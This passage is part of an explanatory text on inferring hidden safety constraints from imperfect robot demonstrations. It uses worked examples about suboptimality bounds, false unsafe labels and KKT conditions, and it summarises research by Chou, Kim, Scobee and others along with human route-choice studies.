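A loose bound on suboptimality weakens the inference less when the detour is large. If the owner's waypoint is at distance r from (1,0), the demonstration proves that a disc with squared radius (r² − δ)/(1+δ) is unsafe. With δ = 0.5, a waypoint at distance 2 gives a disc of radius 1.53, about three quarters of the radius for an optimal demonstrator. A waypoint at distance 0.7 proves nothing, because r² is less than δ.

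When two demonstrations of the same trip are both within the allowed margin, the robot learns more from the less efficient one. Suppose the owner drives a short trip twice, at costs of 4 and 4.3, and both drives are within 10 percent of c*, the cost of the best safe route. The first drive gives a lower bound on c* of 4/1.1, or about 3.64. The second raises that bound to 4.3/1.1, or about 3.91, which increases the proved radius from 0.90 to 0.98. The robot loses information when the owner drives better than the margin requires, because it has to allow for waste that didn't occur. If the owner used the whole margin, c/(1+δ) would equal c* and the robot would lose nothing.

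### Why short segments prove less

Short segments help the learner locate the unsafe state, but when the demonstrator is only near-optimal, a cheaper replacement for a segment is not necessarily unsafe. The bound limits the excess cost of the whole trip, and all of that excess may fall within the one segment.

Let C be the cost of the whole demonstration, and suppose the learner replaces a segment of cost s with one of cost s′. The new trajectory costs C − s + s′. It is certainly unsafe only if this is less than C/(1+δ), which means

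s − s′ > δC/(1+δ).

This condition follows from the definitions of the cost and δ. The saving must exceed the most the owner could have wasted on the whole trip, however short the segment is.

Now suppose the two steps around the disc are part of a longer drive. They still cost 4, and no waypoint can bring them below 2, so the largest possible saving is 2. For δ = 0.1, the results are:

| Cost of the whole trip | Saving needed | Radius proved unsafe |
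|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 10 | more than 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 20 | more than 1.82 | 0.30 |
| 22 | more than 2 | none |

At a trip cost of 20, the proved disc has one ninth of the area it would have if the same two steps were a separate trip, and at a trip cost of 22 it disappears.

A learner that considered the segment alone and compared its cost with 4/1.1 would get a radius of 0.90 every time, and it could be wrong. In the trip of cost 20, suppose the waypoint at distance 0.45 from (1,0) is dry. Using it would reduce the cost of the two steps to about 2.4 and the cost of the trip to 18.4. The owner's 20 is less than 9 percent above 18.4, so the trip is within the 10 percent bound, but the learner would have marked a dry point as wet. This comparison is valid only under the stronger premise that the owner is within 10 percent of optimal on every segment.

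The learner can replace several segments at once to get a larger saving, but the label becomes less specific. Suppose the trip of cost 22 contains two such bends, each costing 4. Straightening either one saves 2, which isn't enough to show that the new trajectory is unsafe. Straightening both saves 4, so that trajectory is certainly unsafe, but the label means only that at least one of the two midpoints is wet. If a later demonstration passes through one midpoint, the learner can conclude that the other is wet.

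A simpler remedy, when the robot can choose its tasks, is to ask for short trips. If the owner drives only the two steps around the disc, and the 10 percent bound holds for that trip too, the proved radius is 0.90 again.

### Probable labels and the driving simulator

The strict threshold discards every alternative between c/(1+δ) and c. Chou and colleagues note that when δ is large, the learner may have little left to learn from. They propose keeping these alternatives and giving each a probability p of being unsafe.

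The integer program cannot represent probabilities, so the learner relaxes it by giving each cell a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the cell is unsafe. The numbers on a demonstration must still add up to 0, and those on an alternative that is unsafe with probability p must add up to at least p.

This inequality holds because the cells' probabilities sum to the expected number of unsafe cells on the trajectory. The trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell with probability p and none otherwise, so the expected number is at least p. This argument doesn't require the cells to be independent, so it also holds for a puddle that covers several neighboring squares.

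If an alternative with p = 0.5 crosses two unvisited cells, F and G, the solver may assign 0.5 to F and 0 to G, or 0.25 to each. The smoothness prior, which favors maps where neighboring cells have similar values, helps determine the split. Now suppose a single unvisited cell must have a value of at least 0.5 and its four neighbors are fixed. If one neighbor is unsafe and three are safe, the prior alone would give the cell 0.25, and the label raises this to 0.5. If three neighbors are unsafe, the prior gives 0.75 and the label has no effect.

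So the numbers on the finished map reflect both evidence about the owner and assumptions about the shape of puddles. They also don't combine evidence from different demonstrations as probabilities normally would. If two demonstrations each give a cell a probability of 0.5, and the owner's lapses on the two trips were unrelated, the robot has reason to assign a higher probability, but the program still requires only 0.5.

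The relaxed program also weakens some labels. If F and G are the only unvisited cells on a trajectory that is unsafe with probability 1, the integer program must mark at least one of them unsafe, but the relaxed program can give each a value of 0.5. If such a trajectory has only one unvisited cell, that cell still gets a value of 1, which proves it is unsafe. The values of other cells do not prove them unsafe, and Chou and colleagues state that the relaxed program's estimate is not guaranteed to stay inside the true unsafe set.

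They tested the probabilities on people in a driving simulator. The drivers steered a Dubins car around an orange box and between trees, and the cost was travel time. For a demonstration of cost c, the learner treated an alternative as follows:

| Cost of the alternative | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| below 0.9c | 1 |
| 0.925c | 0.75 |
| 0.95c | 0.5 |
| 0.975c | 0.25 |
| c | 0 |

The cutoff of 0.9 corresponds to δ of about 0.11. Between 0.9c and c, the probability falls linearly. A robot would get this line if it treated every value of c* in that range as equally likely and calculated the probability that c* exceeded the alternative's cost. This gives a lower bound, since an alternative that costs more than c* can also be unsafe, but the inequality requires only a lower bound. Chou and colleagues present the figures as beliefs about the drivers. A different belief, such as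 that most drivers waste only 1 or 2 percent, would give higher probabilities to most of these alternatives.

With ten demonstrations, the map had a higher error than in any of their other experiments. They expected this, because some labels may be wrong. Part of the difference may come from the error measure, which depends on the number of cells. If the same fraction of cells is wrong, a map with a quarter as many cells has twice the error. The cells here were 1 unit wide, compared with 0.5 in the polygon experiment with the same type of car.

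The simulator also had the coarse time sampling that caused false conclusions in the polygon experiment. Chou and colleagues' theorem therefore shows only that the guaranteed-unsafe cells lie within about 10 units of the true unsafe set, a distance roughly equal to the width of the map.

### Dropped labels and the virtual-reality arm

Another way to handle doubtful labels is to let the solver drop some of them. Chou and colleagues do this for unsafe sets with a known general shape, such as a box. Normally, each trajectory labeled unsafe must have at least one state inside the unsafe set. The learner replaces "at least 1" with "at least v", where v is a *slack variable* for that trajectory that can be 0 or 1. If v is 1, the label counts as before. If v is 0, the condition always holds, so the label has no effect. The solver looks for the shape that lets it drop the fewest labels without dropping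 any demonstrations.

If the bound is true and every sampled trajectory is exact, the true unsafe set satisfies all the labels and the solver drops none of them. Chou and colleagues add slack variables for cases where no shape fits all the labels, which can happen when demonstrations are suboptimal or sampling is imperfect.

For example, suppose the unsafe set is a single interval on a line, and the point 4 is known to be safe because a demonstration visited it. Three trajectories labeled unsafe each have one uncertain state, at 2, 3 and 6 respectively. Any interval that contains both 2 and 6 also contains 4, so no interval fits all three labels. The solver drops the label at 6, because keeping it would require dropping the other two.

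That choice is reasonable if each label is independent evidence, but the labels at 2 and 3 may both come from one trip on which the owner drove unusually badly. In that case, the map marks dry floor as wet and leaves out the varnish at 6. A learner can draw hundreds of alternatives from a single demonstration, so the count depends partly on how many it samples.

Once the solver can drop labels, the true unsafe set may no longer be among the candidate sets. A state in every candidate set is guaranteed to be unsafe only if the labels the solver kept are correct.

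Slack variables would remove few false labels on a plain grid, because the solver can always mark every unvisited cell unsafe. It would drop a label only when all of that label's cells are known to be safe. Assuming a shape for the unsafe region exposes more of the conflicts.

Chou and colleagues used slack variables in a second version of the experiment with the seven-joint robot arm. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset recorded five demonstrations by dragging the arm's gripper from given starts to given goals. The safe poses again formed a six-dimensional box, but the two restricted tilt angles could now be up to about 7 degrees from level. The third angle, α, was unrestricted.

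The experimenters asked the person to keep the sum of squared changes in the joint angles small. This cost is hard to judge by eye because the person was moving the gripper and the joints followed. The learner again used a cutoff of 0.9 but assigned no probabilities. It labeled an alternative unsafe if its cost was less than 0.9 times the demonstration's, and ignored the other alternatives.

With the first four demonstrations, the learner overestimated the unsafe set by ruling out some values of α, although the true constraint allowed all of them. In the fifth demonstration, α came close to both ends of its range, −π and π. Because the learner modeled the safe set as a box, it also classified the values in between as safe, which removed most of the overestimate. The final result matched the true constraint well, though less closely than the result from optimal demonstrations.

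Chou and colleagues give two reasons for the overestimate. They didn't know an exact bound on the person's excess cost, and they had reduced each continuous recording to ten time steps. Short segments could also have contributed, because the learner sampled replacements for parts of each demonstration, and a cutoff of 0.9 on a segment's own cost would require the person to be near-optimal on every segment.

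The learner's conclusions about safe poses were more reliable. When the safe set is a box, the learner can prove a pose safe only if it lies in the smallest box containing all the demonstrated poses. The true safe box contains that smaller box even if some unsafe labels are wrong. So although a wrong label can make the robot too cautious, it won't lead the robot to treat a forbidden pose as proved safe.

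### Declared bounds in reward learning

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also uses suboptimality bounds, but for the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward is not. It considers several imperfect demonstrators who share one unknown reward. Each has a declared bound ε on how far their expected reward may fall short of the best possible.

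For each demonstrator, the learner keeps every reward function under which the shortfall is at most ε. It then keeps only the reward functions that pass this test for all the demonstrators. Let d be a list of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, and let r be the list of rewards. The policy's total reward is proportional to r·d, and the test for demonstrator k is

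r·d − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every possible policy d.

When an alternative beats the demonstrator by more than the bound, Chou and colleagues conclude that the alternative breaks a hidden constraint. Kim and colleagues assume there is no hidden constraint, so they conclude instead that the reward function is wrong.

Their bound is a fixed amount, while δ is a percentage. Doubling every reward would double every shortfall, so they require the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

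Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions, and the true one stays in the set as long as the declared bounds are correct. Kim and colleagues also prove that the learner can come close to the right set without any near-optimal demonstrator if the demonstrators together cover enough of the task. One condition is that the demonstrators who rule out wrong rewards have shortfalls close to their declared bounds. Similarly, the drive with a cost of 4.3 was more informative than the drive with a cost of 4 because its shortfall was closer to its declared bound.

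Unlike the slack variables, this method doesn't favor whichever choice is most common among the demonstrators. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, one demonstrator nearly always picks the better of two actions and has a small bound on its shortfall. Many others always pick the worse action and have a bound of 1, the largest possible shortfall. If there are enough of them, a standard method that finds the reward under which all the recorded choices are most probable will favor the worse action. In Kim and colleagues' method, the bounds of 1 rule out no rewards, so the good demonstrator alone determines the result.

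They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured error as how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by the learned reward. The average error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while the standard method's error barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a test with a small language model, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. On average, the trained model scored a correct answer above an answer with one wrong tool in 70 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the standard method.

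The theory takes the declared bounds as given. In the experiments, Kim and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for every demonstrator, even in a second grid test where one demonstrator knew a single portal and another knew all twenty, so the value did not reflect what each demonstrator could do. When nobody knows the bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and gradually tightening them while monitoring how well the learned reward performs on validation data. They list the need for known bounds as a limitation and leave a more principled way of choosing them to future work.

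## What happens when the demonstrator is worse than assumed

The bound δ is an assumption about how well the owner drives. The robot can't check it directly because it doesn't know the cost of the best safe route. If the owner drives worse than the bound allows, some of the routes the robot labels unsafe may be dry.

In the one-waypoint example, the owner's path through (1,1) cost 4. A robot that assumed δ = 0.1 would label every path that costs less than 3.64 unsafe, and so mark a disc of radius 0.90 as wet. Suppose the varnish covers only a disc of radius 0.82. The best safe path then costs about 3.33, and the owner's path cost 20 percent more than that. The waypoints between 0.82 and 0.90 from the center are dry, but the robot labels them unsafe because the paths through them cost less than 3.64. This dry ring makes up about 19 percent of the area that the robot treats as proved wet.

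### How a false label spreads

The floor with cells A to G shows how a single false label affects the integer program. As before, demonstrations have visited A, B, C and D, and E is wet, but this time F and G are both dry. The owner overlooked the shortcut A–F–G–C, so the robot wrongly labels it unsafe.

| Newest information | Unsafe sets that remain | Guaranteed unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A–E–B is unsafe (true) | {E}, {E, F}, {E, G}, {E, F, G} | E |
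| A–F–G–C is unsafe (false) | {E, F}, {E, G}, {E, F, G} | E |
| A demonstration visits F | {E, G} | E, G |
| A demonstration visits G | none | the program has no solution |

The true unsafe set is {E}. The false label removes it from the version space in the second row, so every remaining set is wrong. The robot sees no sign of this, because the remaining sets differ on F and G, and the only cell they all include, E, is wet.

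Then the owner drives through F. This demonstration is safe and may be perfectly efficient, but it leaves G as the only cell that could explain the false label, so the robot concludes that G is wet. The first three rows match the earlier version of this example, in which G was wet, so no algorithm could tell the two floors apart from these data.

Only a trip through G reveals the contradiction, because the cells on A–F–G–C must then add up to both 0 and at least 1. Good data can therefore produce a false guarantee before exposing it. If a single trip had crossed both F and G, the error would have shown immediately. If the owner never has a reason to cross G, the error never shows, and the robot won't discover it alone because it now avoids G.

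A false label with k unvisited cells produces no guarantee until demonstrations have visited k − 1 of them. Short segments often have only one unvisited cell, in which case a false label produces a false guarantee immediately.

One alternative wrongly labeled unsafe is enough to mark a safe cell as unsafe. Correct labels can't reverse this, because no label requires a cell to be safe. Only a demonstration through the cell can show that it is safe. Sampling more alternatives therefore doesn't average out the error. In the one-waypoint example, each extra sample from the dry ring can mark another dry cell as wet.

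A contradictory program also breaks the test for guaranteed-unsafe cells. If the program has no solution to begin with, it still has none when a cell is forced to be safe, so the test marks every unvisited cell as guaranteed unsafe. The learner has to check that the program has a solution before testing individual cells.

### Overcautious on a grid, dangerous with an assumed shape

A false guarantee that G is unsafe makes the robot take a small detour if G is in the middle of an open floor, but leaves it with no route to the kitchen if G is the only doorway. On a plain grid, the false label can't send the robot into the varnish, because only a demonstration can show that a cell is safe.

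A prior removes this protection. Suppose a correct label covers two unvisited cells, H and J, and only H is wet. A false label covers J and K, which are both dry. A learner that prefers the smallest unsafe set marks only J, because J accounts for both labels, and treats H as dry. Without the false label, H and J would have tied.

Assuming a shape for the unsafe region can do more harm, because a false label can then lead the robot to guarantee that unsafe states are safe. Suppose the robot measures its position along a corridor and correctly assumes that the varnish covers a single interval, which in fact runs from 4 to 6. Demonstrations have visited positions 1 and 3, and the robot has one false label, whose only uncertain state is at 2. The robot infers that the interval contains 2 but neither 1 nor 3, and so lies between 1 and 3. It therefore treats everything beyond 3 as guaranteed safe,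 including position 5, in the middle of the varnish.

The same inference would have been valid if the label had been true. Other data may not reveal the mistake. A correct label whose only uncertain state is at 5 would reveal it, because no interval contains 2 and 5 without containing 3. But if a correct label has uncertain states at both 2 and 5, an interval around 2 already explains it, so the mistake stays hidden. If the solver may drop labels, it will drop one correct label at 5 to keep two false labels at 2, and the robot will still consider position 5 safe.

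In the virtual-reality experiment with the robot arm, false labels could not have this effect because the box described the *safe* set. Chou and colleagues remark in discussing that experiment that the learned safe set stays inside the true one for all box parameterizations. This does not hold in the corridor, where the box describes the unsafe set and a label is false.

### How far people's routes exceed the shortest

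Setting δ too low is the simplest way to get false labels, so it would help to know how inefficient people usually are. Travel researchers have compared many real routes with the shortest ones available. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) tracked residents of the Minneapolis–St. Paul area by GPS for 8 to 13 weeks and found that most of them did not choose the shortest path. If the cost is path length, δ = 0 is wrong for most of these people.

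Choosing a different value for δ is harder. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* found that about 28 percent of travelers' routes coincided completely with the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Allowing routes to differ by 10 percent raised this to 37.6 percent. But two routes with no street in common can take the same time, so these percentages, which are based on overlap, don't measure how much time the other travelers lost.

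*Discovering Cyclists' Visual Preferences Through Shared Bike Trajectories and Street View Images* (2024) comes closer to providing a figure for δ. The mean logarithm of distance was 2.9 for the routes people cycled and 2.6 for the corresponding shortest paths. The typical route was therefore about 35 percent longer than the shortest if these are natural logarithms, or about twice as long if they are base-ten logarithms. In the one-waypoint example, δ = 0.35 would leave the robot with 48 percent of the disc, and δ = 1 would leave it with none. These values are averages, but δ has to cover the worst demonstration, so they would be too low for many trips.

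The right value also depends on trip length. In *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) analyzed 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. The walks were consistently longer than the shortest path, and the relative excess grew with the distance between start and goal, with most of the increase occurring by about 1 kilometer. A bound measured on short trips could therefore be too low for longer ones.

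A small inefficiency can produce a false label. In one of their examples, a pedestrian walked 938 meters when the shortest path was 935 meters. A learner that assumed an optimal demonstrator and used distance as the cost would label the shorter path unsafe, but with δ = 0.01 it would not. Gräßle and Kretz (2010), in *An Example of Complex Pedestrian Route Choice*, ask how many pedestrians could tell which of two routes is shorter when they differ by 1 percent.

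However, these walkers may not have been trying to minimize distance. Bongiorno and colleagues found that people tend to choose different routes when the start and goal are swapped. Someone who minimized distance but misjudged street lengths would have the same preferences in both directions. A model in which people prefer streets that point toward their goal explained more of the walks than a model with misjudged lengths. It explained 68 percent of walks when the start and goal were 150 meters apart and 53 percent when they were 1 kilometer apart. The paper also lists influences that it didn't model, such as weather, crowds, slopes and neighborhood safety.

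Gräßle and Kretz observed large numbers of pedestrians avoiding the shorter and quicker of two nearly symmetrical routes, apparently for many different reasons. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) includes the shortest path alongside riders' observed routes, as an alternative they did not choose. A constraint learner makes the same comparison, but attributes the whole difference to constraints. The e-bike study takes observed routes to reflect travelers' preferences, constraints and awareness of routes, and doesn't infer that the unchosen path was forbidden.

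Labeling a shorter route unsafe is an error whether the owner failed to notice it or disliked it, but the fix depends on which it was. Someone who walks an extra 200 meters for the shade may be choosing very efficiently by a different standard, in which case the learner needs a better cost function more than a larger δ.

City walks are also an imperfect guide to how well people steer robots. A person who can see the whole room and has been told to keep the path short will probably do better than a pedestrian crossing Boston. The travel data mainly show that the learner shouldn't choose a small δ without measuring. One way to measure is to ask the owner to drive the robot across a floor known to be dry, where the lowest possible cost can be computed, and see how far the owner's cost exceeds it. This would give an estimate for that person and that kind of trip, though not a guarantee.

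### Going around the wrong side

A careful demonstrator can still exceed any reasonable bound by going around the wrong side of an obstacle. In the one-waypoint example, suppose the varnish covers the rectangle from x = 0 to x = 2 and from y = −0.5 to y = 1, and points exactly on its edge are dry. Passing below the varnish through (1, −0.5) costs 2.5, but the owner passes above it through (1, 1), which costs 4. No small change improves this path, so it is locally optimal, but it costs 60 percent more than the best one. A learner that assumes global optimality marks the entire disc of radius 1 as unsafe, even though about a fifth of the disc lies below the varnish and is dry.

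Chou and colleagues' 2020 local-optimality learner handles such cases with the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions*, a set of equations and inequalities that a locally optimal solution must normally satisfy.

The waypoint cost was 2[(x − 1)² + y²] + 2. At (1,1), its gradient, the direction in which the cost rises fastest, is (0, 4). Moving down would therefore have saved cost, so something must have been in the way. Suppose the learner knows that the obstacle is a box and considers whether its top edge, at an unknown height b, was responsible. Staying above that edge means b − y ≤ 0, and the gradient of b − y is (0, −1). The KKT conditions require a number λ ≥ 0 for which

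(0, 4) + λ(0, −1) = (0, 0) and λ(b − 1) = 0.

The first equation gives λ = 4. Since λ isn't zero, the second gives b = 1, which is the correct height. The conditions don't determine the box's lower edge, so this learner doesn't mark the dry floor underneath as unsafe. It also can't prove that the wet floor in the middle is unsafe, since a very thin box would also satisfy the conditions.

Chou and colleagues compared this KKT method with their earlier sampling method in two simulated tasks. In the first, a seven-joint robot arm served drinks at a bar. It had to avoid the bar top and the cabinet, keep the drink level, and stay out of a box-shaped region around the customer. These constraints had 15 unknown parameters, and a person in virtual reality supplied five suboptimal demonstrations. The KKT method took 17.2 seconds to fit the parameters and recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely.

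The sampling method learned the limits on the drink's tilt fairly well, but its accuracy dipped at times as demonstrations were added. Chou and colleagues attribute these dips to cheaper trajectories that were actually safe, which is direct evidence that human demonstrations can produce false labels. The method also never learned that the bar top or the cabinet was unsafe, but for a different reason. The whole arm had to avoid collisions, so the learner tracked 18 points on it. This multiplied the number of variables in its program by 18 and limited how many sampled trajectories it could use.

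In the second task, a quadrotor flew between buildings under limits on its position, angles, angular velocities and controls. There were 23 unknown parameters and six demonstrations, and the KKT method took 19.4 seconds. Chou and colleagues gave the sampling method the exact cost function, but gave the KKT method only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each of the cost's weights. The two methods performed similarly on some of the simpler constraints, such as the safe angular velocities. The sampling method had trouble with the unsafe sets and the position constraints, and its accuracy fluctuated greatly.

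Chou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations in the quadrotor test to imperfect sampling and the difficulty of telling several unknown constraints apart. A trajectory might be unsafe because it hits a building or because it tilts too far, and new data could make the solver switch from one explanation to the other. An optimization program generated the demonstrations, so human error can't explain the fluctuations, and the test is better evidence about the limits of sampling than about poor demonstrators.

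### Routes the demonstrator could not see

A demonstrator who can see only part of the scene may not be even locally optimal. Suppose the owner steers the robot by watching its camera feed, and the sofa hides a dry gap. The owner takes the best route around the furniture in view. The robot, which has a complete map of the furniture, labels the shorter route through the gap unsafe because the owner didn't take it.

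Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, study a demonstrator that plans the shortest path around the obstacles it has seen so far, follows that path a little way, and plans again as more comes into view. The resulting path may be neither globally nor locally optimal, so they say that methods that assume either kind of optimality cannot be applied.

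Some of these failures are easy to detect. Suppose the owner drives 3 meters into an alcove, finds no way through, backs out, and completes the trip after driving 16 meters in total. Without the alcove, the route is 10 meters, and the learner labels it unsafe if δ = 0.1. But the demonstration visited every cell on that shorter route, so the program has no solution and the error is obvious. The gap behind the sofa causes no contradiction because no demonstration has entered it.

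Instead of comparing total costs, Knuth and colleagues' learner judges a new path by looking for an arrangement of obstacles that would leave that path open and still lead a demonstrator who planned and replanned in the way described to drive the demonstrated path. If such an arrangement exists, the new path is "possibly safe". If the learner can show that none exists, the path is certainly unsafe.

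In the apartment, the owner couldn't see the gap behind the sofa, so the owner's drive is consistent with the gap being open. The route through it may therefore be safe, although the earlier method would have classified it as unsafe.

This more cautious verdict requires more knowledge and more computation. The learner must know the points from which the demonstrator gathered useful information. The theory also covers only a point-sized robot that sees in all directions, moving in two dimensions among obstacles made of straight line segments. If a suitable arrangement exists, the probability that one version of the search will find it approaches 1 as the search continues, but Knuth and colleagues describe this version as not entirely tractable. Their experiments used a faster search that can miss arrangements, so its failure to find one doesn't by itself prove that a path is unsafe.

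### Routes the demonstrator could not drive

Sometimes a demonstrator knows about the cheaper route but can't take it. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, consider competent experts who are limited by their equipment. In one experiment, people controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along only one axis at a time. A program that imitated them took 100 seconds to pick up an object. The method proposed by Li and colleagues, which learns a measure of progress toward the goal and lets the robot look for faster motions, took 12 seconds.

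Their method learns a reward, not a constraint, but the gap shows the problem a constraint learner would face. If the demonstration took about 100 seconds and the cost was time, the learner would label the 12-second motion unsafe unless δ was above 7.3, and with a bound that large it could prove almost nothing unsafe.

The assumption of known constraints fails here because the learner generated alternatives using the robot's control limits, while the demonstrator was held to the joystick's stricter ones. If the learner knows the joystick's limits, it can apply them when it samples alternatives, and the proof holds again. The opposite error, assuming limits stricter than the demonstrator's, is harmless because every alternative the learner samples was still available to the demonstrator.

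Li and colleagues also use a small grid in which the expert can move only horizontally or vertically. The expert starts at the top left and follows the top row, then the right-hand column, to the goal at the bottom right. The robot can also move diagonally, and a safe diagonal path takes it to the goal in fewer moves.

A constraint learner that allowed diagonal moves would run into a contradiction at the corner. Cutting the corner saves one move and uses only cells that the expert visited, so the label marking this path unsafe must be false. The learner could delete that label and continue. But it could also start the shortcut one cell earlier, replacing four of the expert's moves with two diagonal ones. That path crosses one unvisited cell, so labeling the path unsafe makes the cell guaranteed unsafe, even though it is safe. Deleting the first label would leave the second in place, although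 both errors come from allowing diagonal moves.

### A slightly wrong cost function

*Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, by Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024), measured how errors in the cost function affect a constraint learner. They simulated eight scenes in which an optimal demonstrator steered around one to three rectangular obstacles. The cost included four weights on position and velocity that added up to 1. They then gave the learner slightly wrong weights, raising one and lowering another by the same small amount.

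| Shift in the two weights | Scenes solved within 10 minutes | Overlap with the true obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.994 |
| 0.001 | 75% | 0.869 |
| 0.005 | 37.5% | 0.494 |
| 0.01 | 37.5% | 0.244 |
| 0.02 | 12.5% | 0.242 |

The overlap is the area that the learned and true obstacles share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, so 1 is a perfect match. Shifts in the opposite direction also reduced both figures. With a shift of 0.02, the solver found a solution in only one of the eight scenes.

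Chaubey and colleagues used a method based on the KKT conditions, so we can't apply these numbers directly to a learner that samples cheaper trajectories. The KKT conditions depend on the exact direction in which the cost falls at each step, while the sampling method only checks which of two trajectories costs less. A small error in the weights can reverse that comparison only when the two costs are close.

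If the size of the error has a known limit, the sampling method can allow for it. Suppose the learner's estimate of any trajectory's cost is within 5 percent of the true cost. In the worst case, the learner overstates the demonstration's cost by 5 percent and understates the alternative's by 5 percent. To keep its labels correct, it must multiply its threshold by 0.95/1.05. With δ = 0.1, the threshold falls from 91 percent of the demonstration's cost to 82 percent.

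Chaubey and colleagues propose learning the cost as well. Their method assumes the hidden constraint affects only parts of each demonstration. It estimates the cost weights separately for every three consecutive points, sets aside the places where the estimate is unusual, and learns the cost from the rest. In the simulations this worked as well as knowing the true cost, with an overlap of 0.994. They also tested it on a robot arm that people guided by hand to drop a ball from a cup into a bucket. The method set aside many points where the people had simply moved inefficiently, but it still found the correct constraint.

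### What the learner can do about false labels

A program with no solution is a useful warning that something is wrong, but on a plain grid this happens only after demonstrations have visited every cell of some trajectory labeled unsafe. A solvable program is therefore weak evidence that the labels are true. When the program has no solution, the cause could be an inefficient owner, a wrong cost function, or a grid that doesn't fit the varnish, and the failure alone doesn't identify which.

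Once the alarm sounds, the learner can also put a lower bound on how far the demonstrator was from optimal. Suppose the owner's original route cost 10 and the shortcut A–F–G–C cost 8. If the grid is accurate, the robot knows after trips through both F and G that the shortcut is safe. The best safe route therefore costs at most 8, so the owner's route cost at least 25 percent more than necessary. If the robot had assumed an excess of at most 10 percent, that assumption was false for this trip.

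This undermines other labels too. With δ = 0.1, the robot had labeled every alternative that cost less than 9.09 as unsafe. It now has no reason to believe that those costing 8 or more are unsafe, and those costing less are also in doubt until it chooses a larger bound. Chou and colleagues' remedy of deleting the contradictory trajectory removes only the label that demonstrations have already disproved. Other labels can still mislead the robot if demonstrations have not yet visited all their cells, so the robot should reconsider every label from the same demonstration.

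Having the solver drop as few labels as possible has a similar weakness. If the demonstrator overlooks one gap or uses a joystick that restricts their movements, hundreds of sampled alternatives can be wrongly labeled unsafe for the same reason.

A large enough δ prevents false labels, and this approach suits a demonstrator who is a little inefficient everywhere. It works poorly for someone who goes around the wrong side of an obstacle or uses a slow joystick. In the examples above, δ would have to be at least 0.6 for the obstacle and 7.3 for the joystick, and applying a bound that large to every demonstration would also discard most of the correct labels.

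Assuming only that the demonstration is locally optimal deals with the wrong-side problem directly, and Chou and colleagues showed that this approach can also tolerate some uncertainty about the cost function. But their KKT method needs the equations of the robot's dynamics, while the sampling method needs only a simulator. The KKT method also doesn't help when the demonstrator has to backtrack out of an alcove.

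People are not exactly locally optimal either, as the hand-guided arm showed. For approximate demonstrations, Chou and colleagues let the solver violate some of the KKT conditions slightly and look for the constraint that needs the smallest violations. The regions inferred to be safe and unsafe still tended to stay inside the true ones, but they could not guarantee this, because the size of a KKT violation generally can't be used to work out how far the demonstrator's cost was above the optimum.

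## Later methods that treat a cheaper alternative as evidence

A learner that accepts only proof has to discard many alternatives, and it can't work without a trustworthy bound on the demonstrator or a model of the robot. In 2018, Chou and colleagues relaxed the requirement for proof by giving some alternatives only a probability of being unsafe. Later researchers, mostly in reinforcement learning, went further. They still compare the demonstration with behavior that scores better, but use the comparison to fit a statistical model. Their methods maximize reward instead of minimizing cost, so a cheaper alternative becomes one with a higher reward.

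### A demonstrator who usually picks good routes

In 2019, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Scobee and Sastry, dropped the fixed limit on the demonstrator's excess cost (premise 2). Their demonstrator may take any permitted trajectory, with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the trajectory's total reward. One extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Since even a poor trajectory has some probability, passing up a better one no longer proves that the better one is forbidden, but it is still evidence, because the demonstrator would have been unlikely to pass it up if it were permitted.

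The learner looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. Forbidding some trajectories raises the probability of the rest, so the best constraint forbids the set of trajectories with the highest total probability while still allowing every demonstration.

Suppose there are four routes from the door to the window, the reward is minus the length in meters, and the owner takes the 10-meter route.

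| Route | Length | Nothing forbidden | P forbidden | P and Q forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through P | 8 | 66% | – | – |
| through Q | 9 | 24% | 72% | – |
| the owner's | 10 | 9% | 27% | 95% |
| through R | 13 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.7% |

The learner forbids P first and then Q. Forbidding R as well would raise the probability of the owner's route to 100 percent, even though the route through R is longer than the owner's and so is not evidence against R under the original method. Forbidding an unvisited state can never make the demonstrations less probable, so a learner that only maximized this probability would forbid every state the owner didn't visit.

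To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would hardly improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behavior. In this example, the improvement is the increase in the natural logarithm of the probability of the owner's route. Forbidding R would add 0.05, which is below their threshold of 0.1, so the learner stops without forbidding R. If the route through R were 10.5 meters long, the improvement would be 0.47 and the learner would mark R as unsafe, even though an optimal owner would have skipped that route whether it was wet or dry.

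More drives can correct this mistake. If R were dry, the owner would take the 10.5-meter route on about 38 percent of drives under the model, so the chance of never seeing that route in ten drives is below 1 percent. Under the original proof, ten identical drives provide no more evidence than one.

The remaining guarantee is that, after any number of steps, the learner's search has removed at least 63 percent as much probability as the best possible set of that many constraints would remove. This shows that the constraints explain the demonstrations well, but not that they exist. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, the learner first estimated the reward from people crossing the empty space. It then found the obstacle, but missed some of its squares and marked three squares outside it.

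The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the approach to systems with random outcomes and estimated the demonstrator's tolerance for risk at the same time.

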